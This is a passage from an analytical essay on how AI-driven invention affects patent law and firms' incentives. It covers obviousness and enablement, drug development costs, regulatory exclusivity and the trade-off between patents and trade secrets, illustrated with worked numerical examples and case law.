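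Filing early on predictions has another risk, because later experiments can confirm what an application disclosed but can't fill its gaps. In June 2026 Enanta Pharmaceuticals lost a coronavirus patent because its provisional application, a preliminary filing that secures an early date, did not adequately describe one chemical group that the patent later claimed (Esfandiari (2026), in *CAFC Affirms Enanta Coronavirus Patent Invalid for Lack of Written Description Support*). The patent failed the written description requirement, a separate rule that the application must show the inventor actually had what the patent claims. A firm could easily make the same mistake if it files a long list of AI output and works out afterwards which part matters.

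### Claiming 10,000 compounds after testing 20

Suppose a company's model predicts that 10,000 related compounds will block an enzyme. The company makes 20 of them, and 14 work. It seeks a patent on every compound on the list that blocks the enzyme.

A 70% success rate sounds good, but it depends on which 20 the company picked. Say 12 of them had a chlorine atom at a certain position, and all 12 worked, while only two of the other eight did. If just 400 of the 10,000 compounds have that chlorine, a rough estimate of the number that work is

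$$400 + \tfrac{2}{8} \times 9{,}600 = 2{,}800$$

or 28% of the class. A reader who wants to use one of the other 9,600 has to make it and see, which is very close to what *Amgen* ruled out. The company could reply that 28% is much better than the odds in the antibody cases, and that 10,000 is a small class by comparison. It would still have trouble telling the reader which compounds to choose.

Claiming only the 400 is much safer, particularly if the company can show that the chlorine fills a pocket in the enzyme. That would give the reader a reason to expect the untested compounds to work too. The test results alone wouldn't establish this, because if one in five of the 400 failed, 12 compounds picked at random would still all work about 7% of the time (0.8¹²).

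The safest claim covers only the 14 compounds that worked. But then a rival can pick one of the 388 untested chlorine compounds, run its own trials and share the market. The table illustrates this choice with invented numbers, assuming the drug is worth $100 million to the company if the claim fails.

| Claim | Chance of surviving a challenge | Value if it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
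| All working compounds among the 10,000 | 10% | $900 million | $180 million |
| The 400 with the chlorine | 70% | $800 million | $590 million |
| The 14 that worked | 95% | $500 million | $480 million |

In practice the company would put all three claims in one patent, since a court judges each separately. If a narrower claim always survives when a wider one does, the three together are worth $700 million. Without the broadest claim, the other two are worth $690 million. Claiming the whole list therefore adds only $10 million, much less than finding out what the working compounds have in common.

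### Do the two effects of AI cancel?

AI tools that were public at the filing date count when judging both obviousness and disclosure, so tools that make more inventions obvious should also reduce how much an application needs to teach. The Intellectual Property Owners Association accepts in its *Comments regarding the impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2024) that access to an AI tool could reduce how much a reader needs to experiment.

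In *Amgen Inc. et al. v. Sanofi et al.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the fact that scientists could not always predict how changing one amino acid would affect an antibody. Amgen's own expert had testified that getting from a sequence to a three-dimensional structure was not yet possible and would win somebody a Nobel Prize. In 2024, two of the scientists behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, shared half of the chemistry prize. The same claims might well fail today, because knowing an antibody's structure doesn't tell you whether it will bind to its target and block it. But a reliable public tool that could predict this too would make Amgen's roadmap much more like a set of instructions.

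Even so, the effects don't cancel for most claims. When a claim covers a single compound, enablement was rarely in doubt, so better tools make the claim easier to attack as obvious while barely helping its owner show enablement. The same is largely true of simple mechanical and electrical inventions, where one example can already support a broad claim because the field is predictable.

AI can make a patent claim to a broad class of compounds aimed at a known target more vulnerable on both obviousness and enablement. The claim is invalid if even one compound it covers was obvious, but the application has to enable the claim's full scope. If a public model's top-ranked compounds work one time in ten, that may be enough to make some members of the class obvious, while a reader relying on the model to choose among the rest would be wrong nine times out of ten. Only a much more accurate model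 would enable the full claim, and it would also make more of the class obvious.

Patent claims benefit from AI when the application supplies something the public tools lacked. This is because the skilled person is assumed to have read the application when enablement is judged, but not when obviousness is. If the inventor discovered that an enzyme causes a disease, nobody had reason to run a model on that enzyme before the application, but any reader can afterwards. The same is true if the application publishes measurements that a public model needs to be accurate. AI therefore favours patents based on new problems or new data over patents on individual answers.

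A patent owner who argues that the field is too unpredictable for the invention to be obvious also gives the challenger a reason to doubt that a broad claim is enabled. *Rare Disease Treatment Patents after Amgen* (Voropaev, 2026) raises the issue of breadth for genetic diseases, where a company may want its claims to cover mutations it has never tested.

### When the earlier text is only a prediction

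A machine-written publication must be enabling if a challenger uses it to show anticipation, meaning that this one document already disclosed everything in the claim. The enablement standard is much lower than the one for a patent's own claims. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Decision Invalidating Agilent’s CRISPR Patents* (2025) reports that in *Agilent v. Synthego* (June 2025), the Federal Circuit required only one workable version of what the document described.

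Agilent had two patents on chemically modified guide RNAs, the molecules that direct CRISPR gene-editing tools to the right place in the genome. The prior art cited against them was an abandoned Pioneer Hi-Bred application containing prophetic examples, which describe experiments nobody has carried out. Mark Lemley, arguing for Agilent, said the document "threw everything at the wall" without teaching which of a "quadrillion quadrillion possibilities" would work (Patently-O, *Should Abandoned Applications Be Presumed Enabling?*, 2025). The court disagreed and upheld the decision against the patents. Synthego (2026) announced on 1 April that the Supreme Court had declined to hear Agilent's appeal.

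No AI wrote the Pioneer application, but the reasoning extends easily to AI-written texts. Untested predictions can defeat someone else's patent if one of them works, even though they would not support a broad claim by their author. But in an earlier case, *Impax*, a list of hundreds or thousands of compounds was not enabling. Elsby and Fan (2025), in *Federal Circuit Clarifies that Enablement of Prior Art is a Separate*, explain that the Pioneer application was different because it gave specific sequences and modifications that chemists had long known how to make. A list of AI-generated formulas looks more like *Impax* unless it includes a plausible synthesis for each formula, which would bring it closer to Pioneer.

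According to American Legal Blogger's *The Power of Prophetic Disclosures* (2026), the presumption that a publication works puts only a burden of production on the applicant or patent owner, who must offer a reason or evidence to doubt it but need not prove the whole case. Agilent Technologies' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to make the challenger prove enablement instead. Applicants don't always need an experiment, since the Federal Circuit held in *In re Morsa* (2013) that they can object without an affidavit when a document is deficient on its face. But a fluent AI-generated text may have no visible flaw, and testing it can cost far more than generating it.

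A text whose instructions don't work can't anticipate a claim, but it can still help to show that the claim is obvious. Suppose an AI-written page suggests coating pump blades with a certain polymer to prevent corrosion, but gives a recipe that can't work. If an ordinary textbook explains how to apply the polymer, an examiner can take the idea from the page and the method from the textbook. The examiner must still explain why a pump designer would have combined them and expected success, which is harder if the page comes from a site full of nonsense. A skilled person with AI might not need the textbook, because she could ask her model to correct the recipe.

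## Which research still needs a patent when inventing is cheap

A firm funds a project if it expects the return to cover both the invention cost and the development cost. AI mainly cuts the invention cost, but a firm that loses its patent because the invention is obvious loses money that was helping to pay for both.

Suppose a new product costs $40 million to invent and another $60 million to develop. After allowing for the chance of failure, the firm expects it to earn $120 million with a patent and $50 million without one. Before AI, the firm goes ahead, because $120 million is more than the $100 million total cost. AI then cuts the invention cost to $4 million and the total to $64 million, which makes the project more profitable if the firm can still get a patent. But if the same AI makes the product too obvious to patent, the firm would spend $64 million to earn $50 million, so it drops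 the project. It would do so even if invention were free, because development alone costs more than $50 million.

If development cost only $20 million, the firm would go ahead without a patent, spending $24 million to earn $50 million. Before AI it would have needed the patent, because the total cost would have been $60 million. The table gives the development cost at which the firm breaks even.

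| | With a patent | Without a patent |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI (invention costs $40 million) | $80 million | $10 million |
| After AI (invention costs $4 million) | $116 million | $46 million |

Before AI, projects needed a patent if they cost between $10 million and $80 million to develop. After AI, the range is $46 million to $116 million, which is just as wide but covers more expensive projects. If AI arrives and patents disappear at the same time, firms drop the projects that cost between $46 million and $80 million to develop.

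A higher bar often makes a patent less certain rather than impossible. In the $60 million case, a 20% chance of keeping the patent is enough to break even, since 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 50 = 64. If copying were so easy that the product earned only $10 million without a patent, the firm would need a chance of about 49%. Doubts about patents therefore matter much more in industries where imitators can skip most of the development cost.

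### Patents as windfalls

When development costs $20 million, a patent raises the firm's return from $50 million to $120 million on a product it would have sold anyway. *Patents after the Invention Machine* (De Rassenfosse, 2026) warns that patents may become such "distortionary windfalls" as AI makes candidate inventions cheap. The paper treats drugs and biotechnology as a separate problem because turning an idea into a product still costs so much in those fields.

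The inducement standard that Abramowicz and Duffy favour would avoid such windfalls by limiting patents to inventions that would not otherwise have appeared for a substantial time. They don't say exactly how long, but suggest comparing the delay with the length of the patent. Suppose a firm uses AI to find a better pump seal and starts selling it in 2027. If rivals with the same tools would have sold it in 2028, the patent gives the public one extra year of use in exchange for many years of higher prices. If nobody else would have sold it for 25 years, the public gets a much better deal.

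Abramowicz and Duffy propose looking for signs that an invention would have come soon anyway. One is a rapid fall in the cost of inventing shortly before the invention. Another is that several firms responded to a jump in demand with the same technology, especially if some of them weren't seeking patents. AI could rapidly lower the cost of inventing in many fields at once, so the standard seems to disfavor AI-assisted inventions.

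But Abramowicz and Duffy care about when the finished product reaches the market, not when someone first has the idea. An idea that took an AI system five minutes could deserve a patent if nobody would pay to develop it without one. They also object, for the same reason, to "speculative patents", which describe possible uses of a technology without bringing any product closer to market. Patents on a long list of AI suggestions that the owner never develops would be a clear example. They wouldn't make firms finish a product before getting a patent, because they think this would delay invention. Instead, a court judging the patent later could give the owner credit for developing something that others would not have developed.

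No firm can count on this today. In an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, one federal appeals panel used the inducement standard to strike down a patent, but the full court vacated the decision in 1983.

### Paying for development

De Rassenfosse and colleagues consider the extreme case of a machine that invents at no cost. If its inventions also cost nothing to develop, competing firms would adopt them immediately and customers would get all the benefit. The main remaining reason for patents would be to stop the machine's owner from keeping the inventions secret. But most inventions still need development, and firms may not fund it if they fear being copied.

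They compare the machine to government-funded research in the United States. Before 1980, the government kept the patents on inventions it funded and licensed them non-exclusively, so a firm that developed one couldn't keep rivals out. Federal agencies had licensed fewer than 5% of their 28,000 patents, according to a government report. Where the government let companies keep ownership, 25–30% were licensed. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities and public laboratories patent federally funded inventions and license them exclusively. University patenting and licensing revenue increased afterwards.

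This evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies probably asked to keep the inventions they already planned to use, which would have produced a gap in licensing under any rule. Higher licensing revenue also doesn't necessarily mean more use, since a university earns nothing from an invention anyone can use for free.

Drug research offers more direct evidence. *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* (Roin, 2009) describes a 1962 policy change that made it hard for drug companies to patent compounds first made with National Institutes of Health funding. The companies stopped testing those compounds until a government investigation forced another change. The compounds were as promising as before, so the loss of patents probably explains why the companies stopped, although they may also have been pressuring the government.

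Patents also make it easier to pass an invention to a firm that can develop it. If the invention is secret, potential buyers don't know it exists, so the inventor has to find them. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite evidence that licensing deals happened sooner once the US began publishing applications 18 months after filing, and an estimate that 12–16% of US patents change hands at some point. They expect AI to make such transfers more important, because building an AI system takes different skills from running a factory or a clinical trial. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to develop drugs, has made several deals with large pharmaceutical companies. A company that relies on passing its inventions to other firms has more to lose from weak patents than one that brings all its inventions to market itself.

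### Paying for the AI system

The $4 million invention cost leaves out the cost of building the AI. If a system costs $1 billion and produces 50 successful products, each product has to contribute another $20 million to cover it. A product that costs $20 million to develop would then cost $44 million in total, still less than the $50 million it earns without a patent. But if the system produces only 30 products, each has to contribute about $33 million, which raises the total to $57 million, so nobody would build the system unless they expected patents.

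Once someone has built the system, every patent on its output looks like a windfall, because each new product costs only another $24 million. A government that judged patents at that point would refuse them, and investors who expected this wouldn't pay for the next system. But patenting everything a very productive system invents could pay its builder many times what the system cost. De Rassenfosse and colleagues leave open whether a patent on the system itself would be enough.

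Whether research done with an AI system still needs patents probably depends on who else pays for the system. Investors are putting a lot of money into AI built for drug discovery. Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* reports that Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, raised $5 billion in 2026. Investors have to recover most of that money from drugs that Isomorphic sells or licenses to others. A general-purpose model has millions of other users, so a company might well build it even if nobody could patent the drugs it suggests.

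### Experiments that will probably fail

A firm may need the prospect of a patent to run even a cheap experiment if the experiment is unlikely to succeed. Suppose an experiment costs $4 million, and success would be worth $30 million without a patent or $100 million with one, after development costs. If the chance of success is 80%, the experiment is worth running either way. If the chance is 10%, the expected payoff is $3 million without a patent, which is less than the experiment costs, and $10 million with one.

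The law professor Robert Merges used this kind of reasoning in a 1992 article on non-obviousness, which Abramowicz and Duffy discuss at length. Merges would grant patents to inventors who succeed when a skilled worker, just before the crucial experiment, would have expected it to fail. Under that approach, AI should lead to fewer patents, because a skilled worker with accurate predictions would expect successes that would otherwise have seemed unlikely.

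This is hard to apply to drugs because AI can remove the uncertainty about whether a molecule blocks an enzyme without showing whether blocking the enzyme helps patients. The company usually files for its patent long before it finds out. Merges partly allows for this by proposing a lower bar for very expensive research, and his model implies that patents may encourage development more than invention. But he would not count commercial uncertainty, because he thinks the answer to a hard technical question is more useful to other people than information about what customers want. Abramowicz and Duffy would count it, because they see no reason for a court to consider scientists' doubts about an experiment but not investors' doubts about the business.

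### Why medicines are the hard case

The obviousness problem is most serious for drugs because generic manufacturers can rely on the original company's clinical trials to get their copies approved, and so avoid most of the development cost. Quinn (2026) warns in *The Patent Disclosure Trap* that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery even as it helps find new medicines.

Roin drew on medicinal-chemistry textbooks and industry interviews, and found that companies check at least three times before clinical trials begin whether they can patent a drug. Chemists first cross off compounds they think are unpatentable. A patent attorney then reviews the few remaining candidates. Finally, lawyers do a thorough audit, which one patent director said happens six to twelve months before the company applies to start trials. Companies often drop an otherwise promising drug if the lawyers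 find an old publication that threatens its patent. They mostly look at US protection, because about half of the industry's profits came from the United States.

The obviousness test makes this worse because drugs that look likely to work are less likely to pass it. In 1965 a court refused a patent on a painkiller that seemed substantially more effective than one of the best painkillers then known, because chemists could have expected the improvement from its structure. Roin predicted in 2009 that more drugs would become unpatentable as chemists got better at predicting how compounds behave, a trend that AI screening speeds up.

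This matters more because obvious small changes to a known compound sometimes produce a much better drug. Roin cites a finding that 81% of the medicines on the World Health Organization's essential list were follow-on products of this type.

Companies don't announce the drugs they drop, though, so nobody knows how many good ones patients have lost. Most of the dropped drugs would probably have failed in trials anyway. Sometimes chemists can switch to a similar, patentable compound, although Roin argues that there is often no good second choice. The interviews are good evidence that companies screen out drugs with weak patents, but measuring the harm requires data on what companies did when their patents weakened.

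One case that did become public is finasteride, a drug for enlarged prostates. The US patent office refused a patent on using it to prevent prostate cancer for lack of novelty, because men already taking it would have been getting that benefit without knowing it. A refusal for obviousness would have the same effect on incentives. The National Cancer Institute paid for a trial instead, and found that the drug reduced the incidence of prostate cancer by almost 25% in men aged 55 and over. Roin concedes that a patent might not have been enough, since prevention trials take about five years longer than most others.

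A company that loses the patent on a molecule may still be able to patent a particular crystal form or dose. But generic manufacturers can often avoid these narrower patents by selling a slightly different version of the same drug.

### How much AI has changed drug development

Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, studied 38 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2019. The median direct cost was $150 million. Adding the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, raised it to $193 million, and including failed drugs raised it to $708 million. The mean was much higher, at $1.31 billion, because a few drugs were extremely expensive to develop. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* estimates a mean direct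 cost of $173 million, which rises to $879 million after the same two adjustments.

These figures include some of the cost of invention as well as development, because Mulcahy and colleagues spread each company's whole research budget, including some early laboratory work, over its clinical trials. Still, counting failures raises the estimate from $193 million to $708 million. Only about 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1, the first stage of human trials, win approval, and clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years (*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*).

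AI has made the work before clinical trials faster. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico went from identifying a biological target for a lung disease to an optimised drug candidate in about 18 months, compared with the typical four to five years. If the company files its patent early in that process, reaching trials sooner leaves more years of protected sales. So AI can make a drug patent more valuable, if the company can still get one.

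The results in patients are less impressive so far. A review of drugs from AI-focused companies found that 21 of 24 succeeded in phase 1 but only 4 of 10 in phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works (*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*). The phase 1 rate of about 87% is well above the historical 40–65% given in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, but that article also notes that most of the AI programmes worked on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. The phase 2 rate is about average, but with only ten drugs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so this doesn't rule out a large improvement.

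Passing phase 1 more often saves surprisingly little money if the later success rates stay the same. Let *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ be the cost of one drug's trials in each phase, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ the chance of passing each one. The trial cost per successful drug is

$$\frac{c_1}{p_1p_2p_3} + \frac{c_2}{p_2p_3} + \frac{c_3}{p_3}$$

The phase 1 success rate, *p*₁, appears only in the first term, which is usually the smallest. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* repeats the FDA's estimates that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3. If the phase 3 rate is 28% and the trials cost $5 million, $20 million and $100 million, each success costs about $651 million. Raising the phase 1 rate to 87% reduces that to only $636 million, because most of the additional drugs still fail in phase 2. Raising the phase 2 rate to 50% instead would reduce it to $551 million.

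AI would therefore have to get better at predicting which drugs help patients before it could cut development costs much. It could do this by choosing better targets, and it might also make trials cheaper. But as of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed because its discovery also relied on physics-based simulation.

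In the opening example, a company without a patent needs AI to cut the $60 million development cost to less than $46 million, a saving of almost a quarter. The evidence so far doesn't show savings that large for medicines.

### Regulatory exclusivity

Even a drug too obvious to patent can get regulatory exclusivity, which keeps out copies that rely on the original company's trials. This exclusivity starts when the regulator approves the drug, whereas a patent's term starts at filing and runs during the trials.

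In the United States, a drug with a new active ingredient gets five years of exclusivity, and a drug with a known ingredient can get three if its maker runs new trials. Biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, get twelve. A drug for a rare disease, usually one affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans, gets seven years in which the FDA won't approve the same drug for the same disease.

The European Union's long-standing rules are more generous for ordinary drugs. For the first eight years, generic manufacturers can't rely on the original trial data in an application, and they can't sell their copy until ten years have passed. An important new use can add an eleventh year. Drugs for rare diseases get ten years. The EU has been revising these rules since 2023, so a drug only now entering trials may get different terms.

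Suppose each year without copies in the opening example is worth $10 million. Twelve years under a patent gives the $120 million return, and five years of US exclusivity gives the $50 million. Seven years would bring in $70 million, enough to cover the $64 million cost. In practice, sales take time to build, so the first few years are usually worth less than the later ones.

Roin found that companies typically want ten or more years without generic competition. Existing exclusivity periods are rarely long enough to replace a patent, so he would have Congress lengthen them. Drugs for rare diseases are sometimes an exception because they need fewer trials and cost less to market. Twelve years is also close to what a patent usually provides, since Roin puts the average delay before generics arrive at ten to fourteen years. In the United States, losing a patent for obviousness should therefore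 matter much less for an antibody than for an ordinary pill.

Exclusivity helps least when the discovery is a new use for an old drug. If generic versions are already on sale, doctors can prescribe them for the new use, and the company that paid for the trials may earn almost nothing.

### Software and materials

Most software needs much less development than a drug does after someone has found the solution. Abramowicz and Duffy want examiners to be especially strict with software patents, because cheaper computing power keeps lowering the cost of inventing and copyright already gives firms some protection. They argue that many software inventions would have appeared only slightly later without patents. A program that needs clinical trials, such as one that diagnoses cancer from scans, is more like a drug.

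However, AI also makes it cheaper for rivals to write their own version of a program. Copyright protects the code but not the idea behind it, so they can legally do this if they don't copy the code. When development cost $20 million in the example, the firm went ahead because it could earn $50 million without a patent. If fast imitation cut those earnings to $20 million, they would no longer cover the $24 million cost of inventing and developing the product, even though both steps were cheap.

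New materials often need patents more than software does but less than drugs do. AI can suggest a promising alloy cheaply, but someone still has to produce it in quantity, and an aircraft manufacturer may test it for years before using it. A rival selling the same alloy usually has to set up its own production and pass the customer's tests too, so it avoids less of the cost than a generic drug manufacturer does. The firm that developed the alloy may therefore earn a reasonable return without a patent. The firm is more at risk if the alloy is easy to analyse and make, because competitors can then copy a recipe that years of testing have shown to work.

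## Choosing between a patent and a secret

A firm that can't rely on a patent can try to keep its invention secret instead. This switch would have little effect on research if secrecy worked about as well as a patent. But the AI tools that weaken a patent by making the invention obvious can also help rivals rediscover it, so both kinds of protection may get worse at once.

### What each is worth

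Suppose an invention earns a profit of *p* a year while the firm has no imitators, and nothing afterwards. The firm discounts future money at a rate *r*. A patent lasts *T* years and has a chance *q* of holding. If it fails, the firm has already published the invention and earns nothing from it. The patent is therefore worth

$$q \times \frac{p\,(1-e^{-rT})}{r}$$

A secret has no expiry date, but the firm runs a yearly risk *h* of losing it, because someone leaks it, works it out from the product or discovers it independently. This risk acts like an addition to the discount rate, so the secret is worth

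$$\frac{p}{r+h}$$

The table assumes a profit of $10 million a year, a discount rate of 10% and a 20-year patent.

| | Chance the patent holds | Yearly risk to the secret | Value of patent | Value of secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 10% | $69 million | $50 million |
| AI weakens the patent | 40% | 10% | $35 million | $50 million |
| AI also helps rivals find the secret | 40% | 30% | $35 million | $25 million |

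In the second row, the firm switches to secrecy and loses $19 million of the original $69 million. In the third, it goes back to patenting, but the invention is worth only half as much as before AI. This loss wouldn't show up in patent counts, because the firm files a patent in both the first and last rows.

If the invention costs $40 million to find and develop, the firm would fund it in the first two cases but not in the third, unless AI also cut the cost below $35 million.

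If the secret has a 10% risk of being lost each year, the patent is the better choice when its chance of holding is above 58%. With a 30% risk, that threshold falls to 29%. With a 2% risk, as there might be for a process that nobody outside the factory sees, it rises to 96%.

### What the formula leaves out

AI will probably keep improving, so the yearly risk to a secret is likely to rise. Models released after the filing date can't make a patented invention obvious, but they can still put a secret at risk. If the risk is 10% for five years and 30% from then on, the secret in the example is worth about $41 million, down from $50 million at a constant 10%. A patent with a 50% chance of holding is worth $43 million, so the firm should file now, even though secrecy looks better at today's risk.

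The formula also overstates what a firm loses when its protection fails. If a court strikes down a patent in its twelfth year, the firm has already earned about 80% of what the full term would have been worth. A rival that rediscovers a secret has good reason to keep it secret too, which leaves two sellers rather than open competition.

A patent can also fail to protect an invention without a court striking it down. Anton, Greene and Yao call a patent weak if courts are fairly likely to overturn it or if rivals can easily get around it. AI could help rivals search for versions that fall just outside the claims, which would lower *q* even for a valid patent.

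Patents have other uses that the formula leaves out. The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) lists blocking rivals, negotiating with them and attracting investors, who may treat a patent as a sign of future profits. A start-up might therefore patent an invention even if keeping it secret would be more profitable.

Firms can often use both patents and secrecy on one project. A drug company can patent a molecule while keeping secret the AI model that found it and the test results for thousands of failed compounds, provided the application still explains how to make and use the molecule. Secrecy alone wouldn't be enough for most drugs, because rivals can work out the molecule from the product, as de Rassenfosse and colleagues point out.

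### Hiding the best inventions

Filing a patent also gives rivals information about what the firm has found. Horstmann, MacDonald and Slivinski (1985), in *Patents as Information Transfer Mechanisms*, model a firm that knows more than its rival about how profitable an imitation would be. A patent may not prevent profitable imitation, so if the firm followed a predictable rule about what to patent, the rival could work out which inventions are worth pursuing. In the model, the firm patents only some of its inventions, and the rival copies the unpatented ones and stays out of the market for the rest.

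In *Little patents and big secrets*, Anton and Yao (2004) model a firm that chooses both whether to patent and how much to reveal. The firm has found a cheaper way to make a product, but its rival doesn't know how much cheaper. If the firm patents the method, the rival can still copy whatever the firm has disclosed, but it risks paying damages.

Suppose a part costs $8 to make. A rival that copies a patented method for making it expects to pay damages of $1 a part, after allowing for the chance that the rival wins in court. If the method cuts the cost to $7.50, copying saves 50 cents a part and costs $1, so the patent holder can safely publish everything. If the method cuts the cost to $4, copying saves $4, so the rival will copy it and pay the $1.

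The firm could avoid this by revealing nothing, but it also benefits from disclosure. A rival that knows the firm's production costs are very low will plan to make less, leaving more of the market to the firm. Anton and Yao suggest that this may partly explain why Ford disclosed so much about its moving assembly line without protecting it.

In their model, the firm patents small improvements and discloses them fully. For medium ones, it patents and discloses part of what it knows. The rival copies that part, and the damages work like a royalty. If patent rights are weak enough, the firm doesn't patent its largest improvements and relies mainly on secrecy.

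If AI halved the chance that a patent is upheld, expected damages in the example would fall from $1 to 50 cents. The firm could then no longer safely publish improvements that save between 50 cents and $1, and it would have more reason to hide those that save more. A fairly small fall in the number of patents could therefore mean a large loss of published knowledge, because the inventions kept secret would be the best ones.

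However, the rival in the main version of this model does no research of its own. It can copy what the firm reveals but can't rediscover what the firm hides, and AI may make such rediscovery easier.

### When a rival may have the same invention

Kultti, Takalo and Toikka's *Simultaneous Model of Innovation, Secrecy, and Patent Policy* illustrates the old problem of independent discovery with the telephone, for which a second application reached the patent office two hours after Alexander Graham Bell's. *Secrecy versus patenting* (2007), by the same economists, shows that firms may patent even when secrecy offers better protection, because not filing often means letting a competitor file.

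In the simplest example, two firms work on the same problem. Each knows whether it has succeeded, but not whether the other has. If one firm keeps the invention secret and the other patents it, the first earns nothing. If both apply for a patent, each has an even chance of getting it.

Suppose a monopoly is worth $100 million and a shared market is worth $40 million to each firm. Suppose also that secrecy works 90% of the time and a patent 70%, and that there is a 50% chance that the rival has made the same invention. The table shows what a successful firm can expect to earn.

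| | If a successful rival keeps it secret | If a successful rival patents it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps it secret | $63 million | $45 million |
| Firm patents it | $70 million | $52.5 million |

Patenting pays better whatever the rival does, so both firms patent and expect $52.5 million each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would expect $63 million if both kept the secret, but neither can trust the other to do so.

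How good a patent has to be depends on the chance that the rival has the invention too. Call that chance *β*. If the rival would patent, the firm should do the same when

$$\frac{\text{strength of patent}}{\text{strength of secrecy}} > \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta/2}$$

If a rival has a 10% chance of making the same invention, a patent has to be about 95% as strong as secrecy for the firm to prefer it. At a 50% chance it has to be only 67% as strong, and at 80% only 33%. If AI leads more firms to the same inventions, they may keep filing patents that they expect to be quite weak.

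But AI could weaken patents enough to change this. If the chance of a matching discovery rises to 80% and the strength of a patent falls to 40%, the firm earns $47 million from secrecy or $40 million from a patent when its rival chooses secrecy. When the rival patents, the firm earns $18 million from secrecy or $24 million from a patent. Each firm then does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so firms could mostly patent in one industry and mostly keep secrets in a similar one.

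A firm that keeps an obvious invention secret loses that secret once a rival's patent application for it is public. The firm may still be able to stay in the market, because the same evidence of obviousness would invalidate the rival's patent.

Kultti and colleagues extend the example to an industry with many firms and many ideas. Every firm uses secrecy if patents are weak, and every firm patents if they are strong. In between, some firms patent and others keep identical inventions secret. Strengthening patents raises research spending only in industries where every firm patents. Where only some do, it just moves more inventions from secrecy into patents.

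If this works in reverse, a higher patentability bar would reduce research mainly in industries that patent nearly everything, such as pharmaceuticals. In industries that mix patents and secrecy, firms would patent less but spend as much on research as before. This is more reassuring than the calculation at the start of this section, but it assumes that secrecy stays as effective as it is now. In the model, each firm also spends less on research when more firms compete for the same number of ideas, however they protect them. AI could increase competition in this way, but it might also open up enough new ideas to offset the effect.

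Anton and Yao predict that firms hide their major inventions, but allowing for simultaneous discovery can reverse this. In *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023), firms patent their most important inventions and keep the small ones secret, which makes sense if losing a major invention to a rival's patent is the greater danger. So if AI mostly weakens patents, firms should hide their major inventions, but if it mostly helps rivals invent faster, they should rush to patent them.

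### Laws that shift the choice

*Secrecy and Patents* explains that a trade secret doesn't have to be inventive, but it must not be "readily ascertainable". A firm can therefore have a valid trade secret in something too obvious to patent, such as the best temperature for a chemical reaction, if finding it took months of routine tests.

AI could narrow this protection too. If a competent engineer can get the temperature from a public model in an afternoon, a former employee accused of stealing it could argue that it was readily ascertainable. Courts would have to decide how much effort that standard allows. They shouldn't simply apply patent law's standard, under which an invention can be obvious even if the routine work was slow and expensive.

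Firms may not know whether their secrets qualify for legal protection until someone challenges them in court. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes breathalyzer software that turned out to be mainly general algorithms, which arguably weren't trade secrets. Nobody could tell this before seeing the code, and disclosing code can destroy any secret it contains.

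Prior-user rights make secrecy safer by letting a firm continue to use an invention that someone else later patents. They remove some of the pressure to file in Kultti and colleagues' example. In the United States, the firm must generally have used the invention commercially for at least a year before the other party's filing date. The rights therefore help less if AI lets several firms find the invention within a few months of each other, because none of them will have used it for a year when the first one files.

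A firm can't rely on secrecy for years and then file for a patent once rivals get close. In *Celanese v. ITC* (2024), the Federal Circuit held that a company couldn't patent a secret process for making a sweetener because it had sold sweetener made with it more than a year before filing. This is another reason to estimate the future risk to a secret rather than the current risk.

Defensive publication suits a firm that needs to use an invention but doesn't expect to keep it secret. The firm publishes a description, which gives up the secret but counts as prior art against anyone who later tries to patent the invention and block the firm from using it. A pump maker might publish 200 minor seal variations that its engineers generated with AI, and keep secret only the method of producing the seal cheaply.

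US law also lets some applicants seek a patent without first giving up the secret. Since a 1999 law took effect, the patent office has published most applications after 18 months, whether or not it has decided to grant them. But an applicant that doesn't file in other countries with similar publication rules can ask the office to keep the application confidential unless it becomes a patent.

This option is valuable when refusals are common. In the second row of the opening table, the patent has a 40% chance of holding. Suppose the office has a 50% chance of granting it, and a granted patent has an 80% chance of surviving. With normal publication, applying is worth $35 million. With a confidential application, the firm keeps its $50 million secret if the office refuses, so applying is worth about $60 million, more than relying on secrecy from the start. However, the firm gives up patents in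 most other major markets, and it still loses everything if a court strikes down the patent after publication.

### How firms protect their inventions

Economists have surveyed firms about these choices since the 1980s. In the Yale survey, Richard Levin and colleagues (1987) asked about 650 research managers to rate several methods of protection from 1 to 7. For products, patents averaged 4.3 and secrecy 3.6. For processes, patents averaged 3.5 and secrecy 4.3. Lead time scored above 5 for both.

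By the early 1990s, secrecy had become more important for products. Wesley Cohen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon asked 1,478 manufacturing laboratories how often each method had been effective. The laboratories reported that for product innovations, secrecy worked 51% of the time, lead time 53% and patents 35%. For processes, secrecy again worked 51% of the time and patents 23%.

*What Proportion of Knowledge is Patented?* (de Rassenfosse, 2025) reports that the laboratories still applied for patents on 49% of their product innovations and 31% of their process innovations. Most of the difference probably arises because processes are easier to hide, which also makes it hard to detect infringement of process patents.

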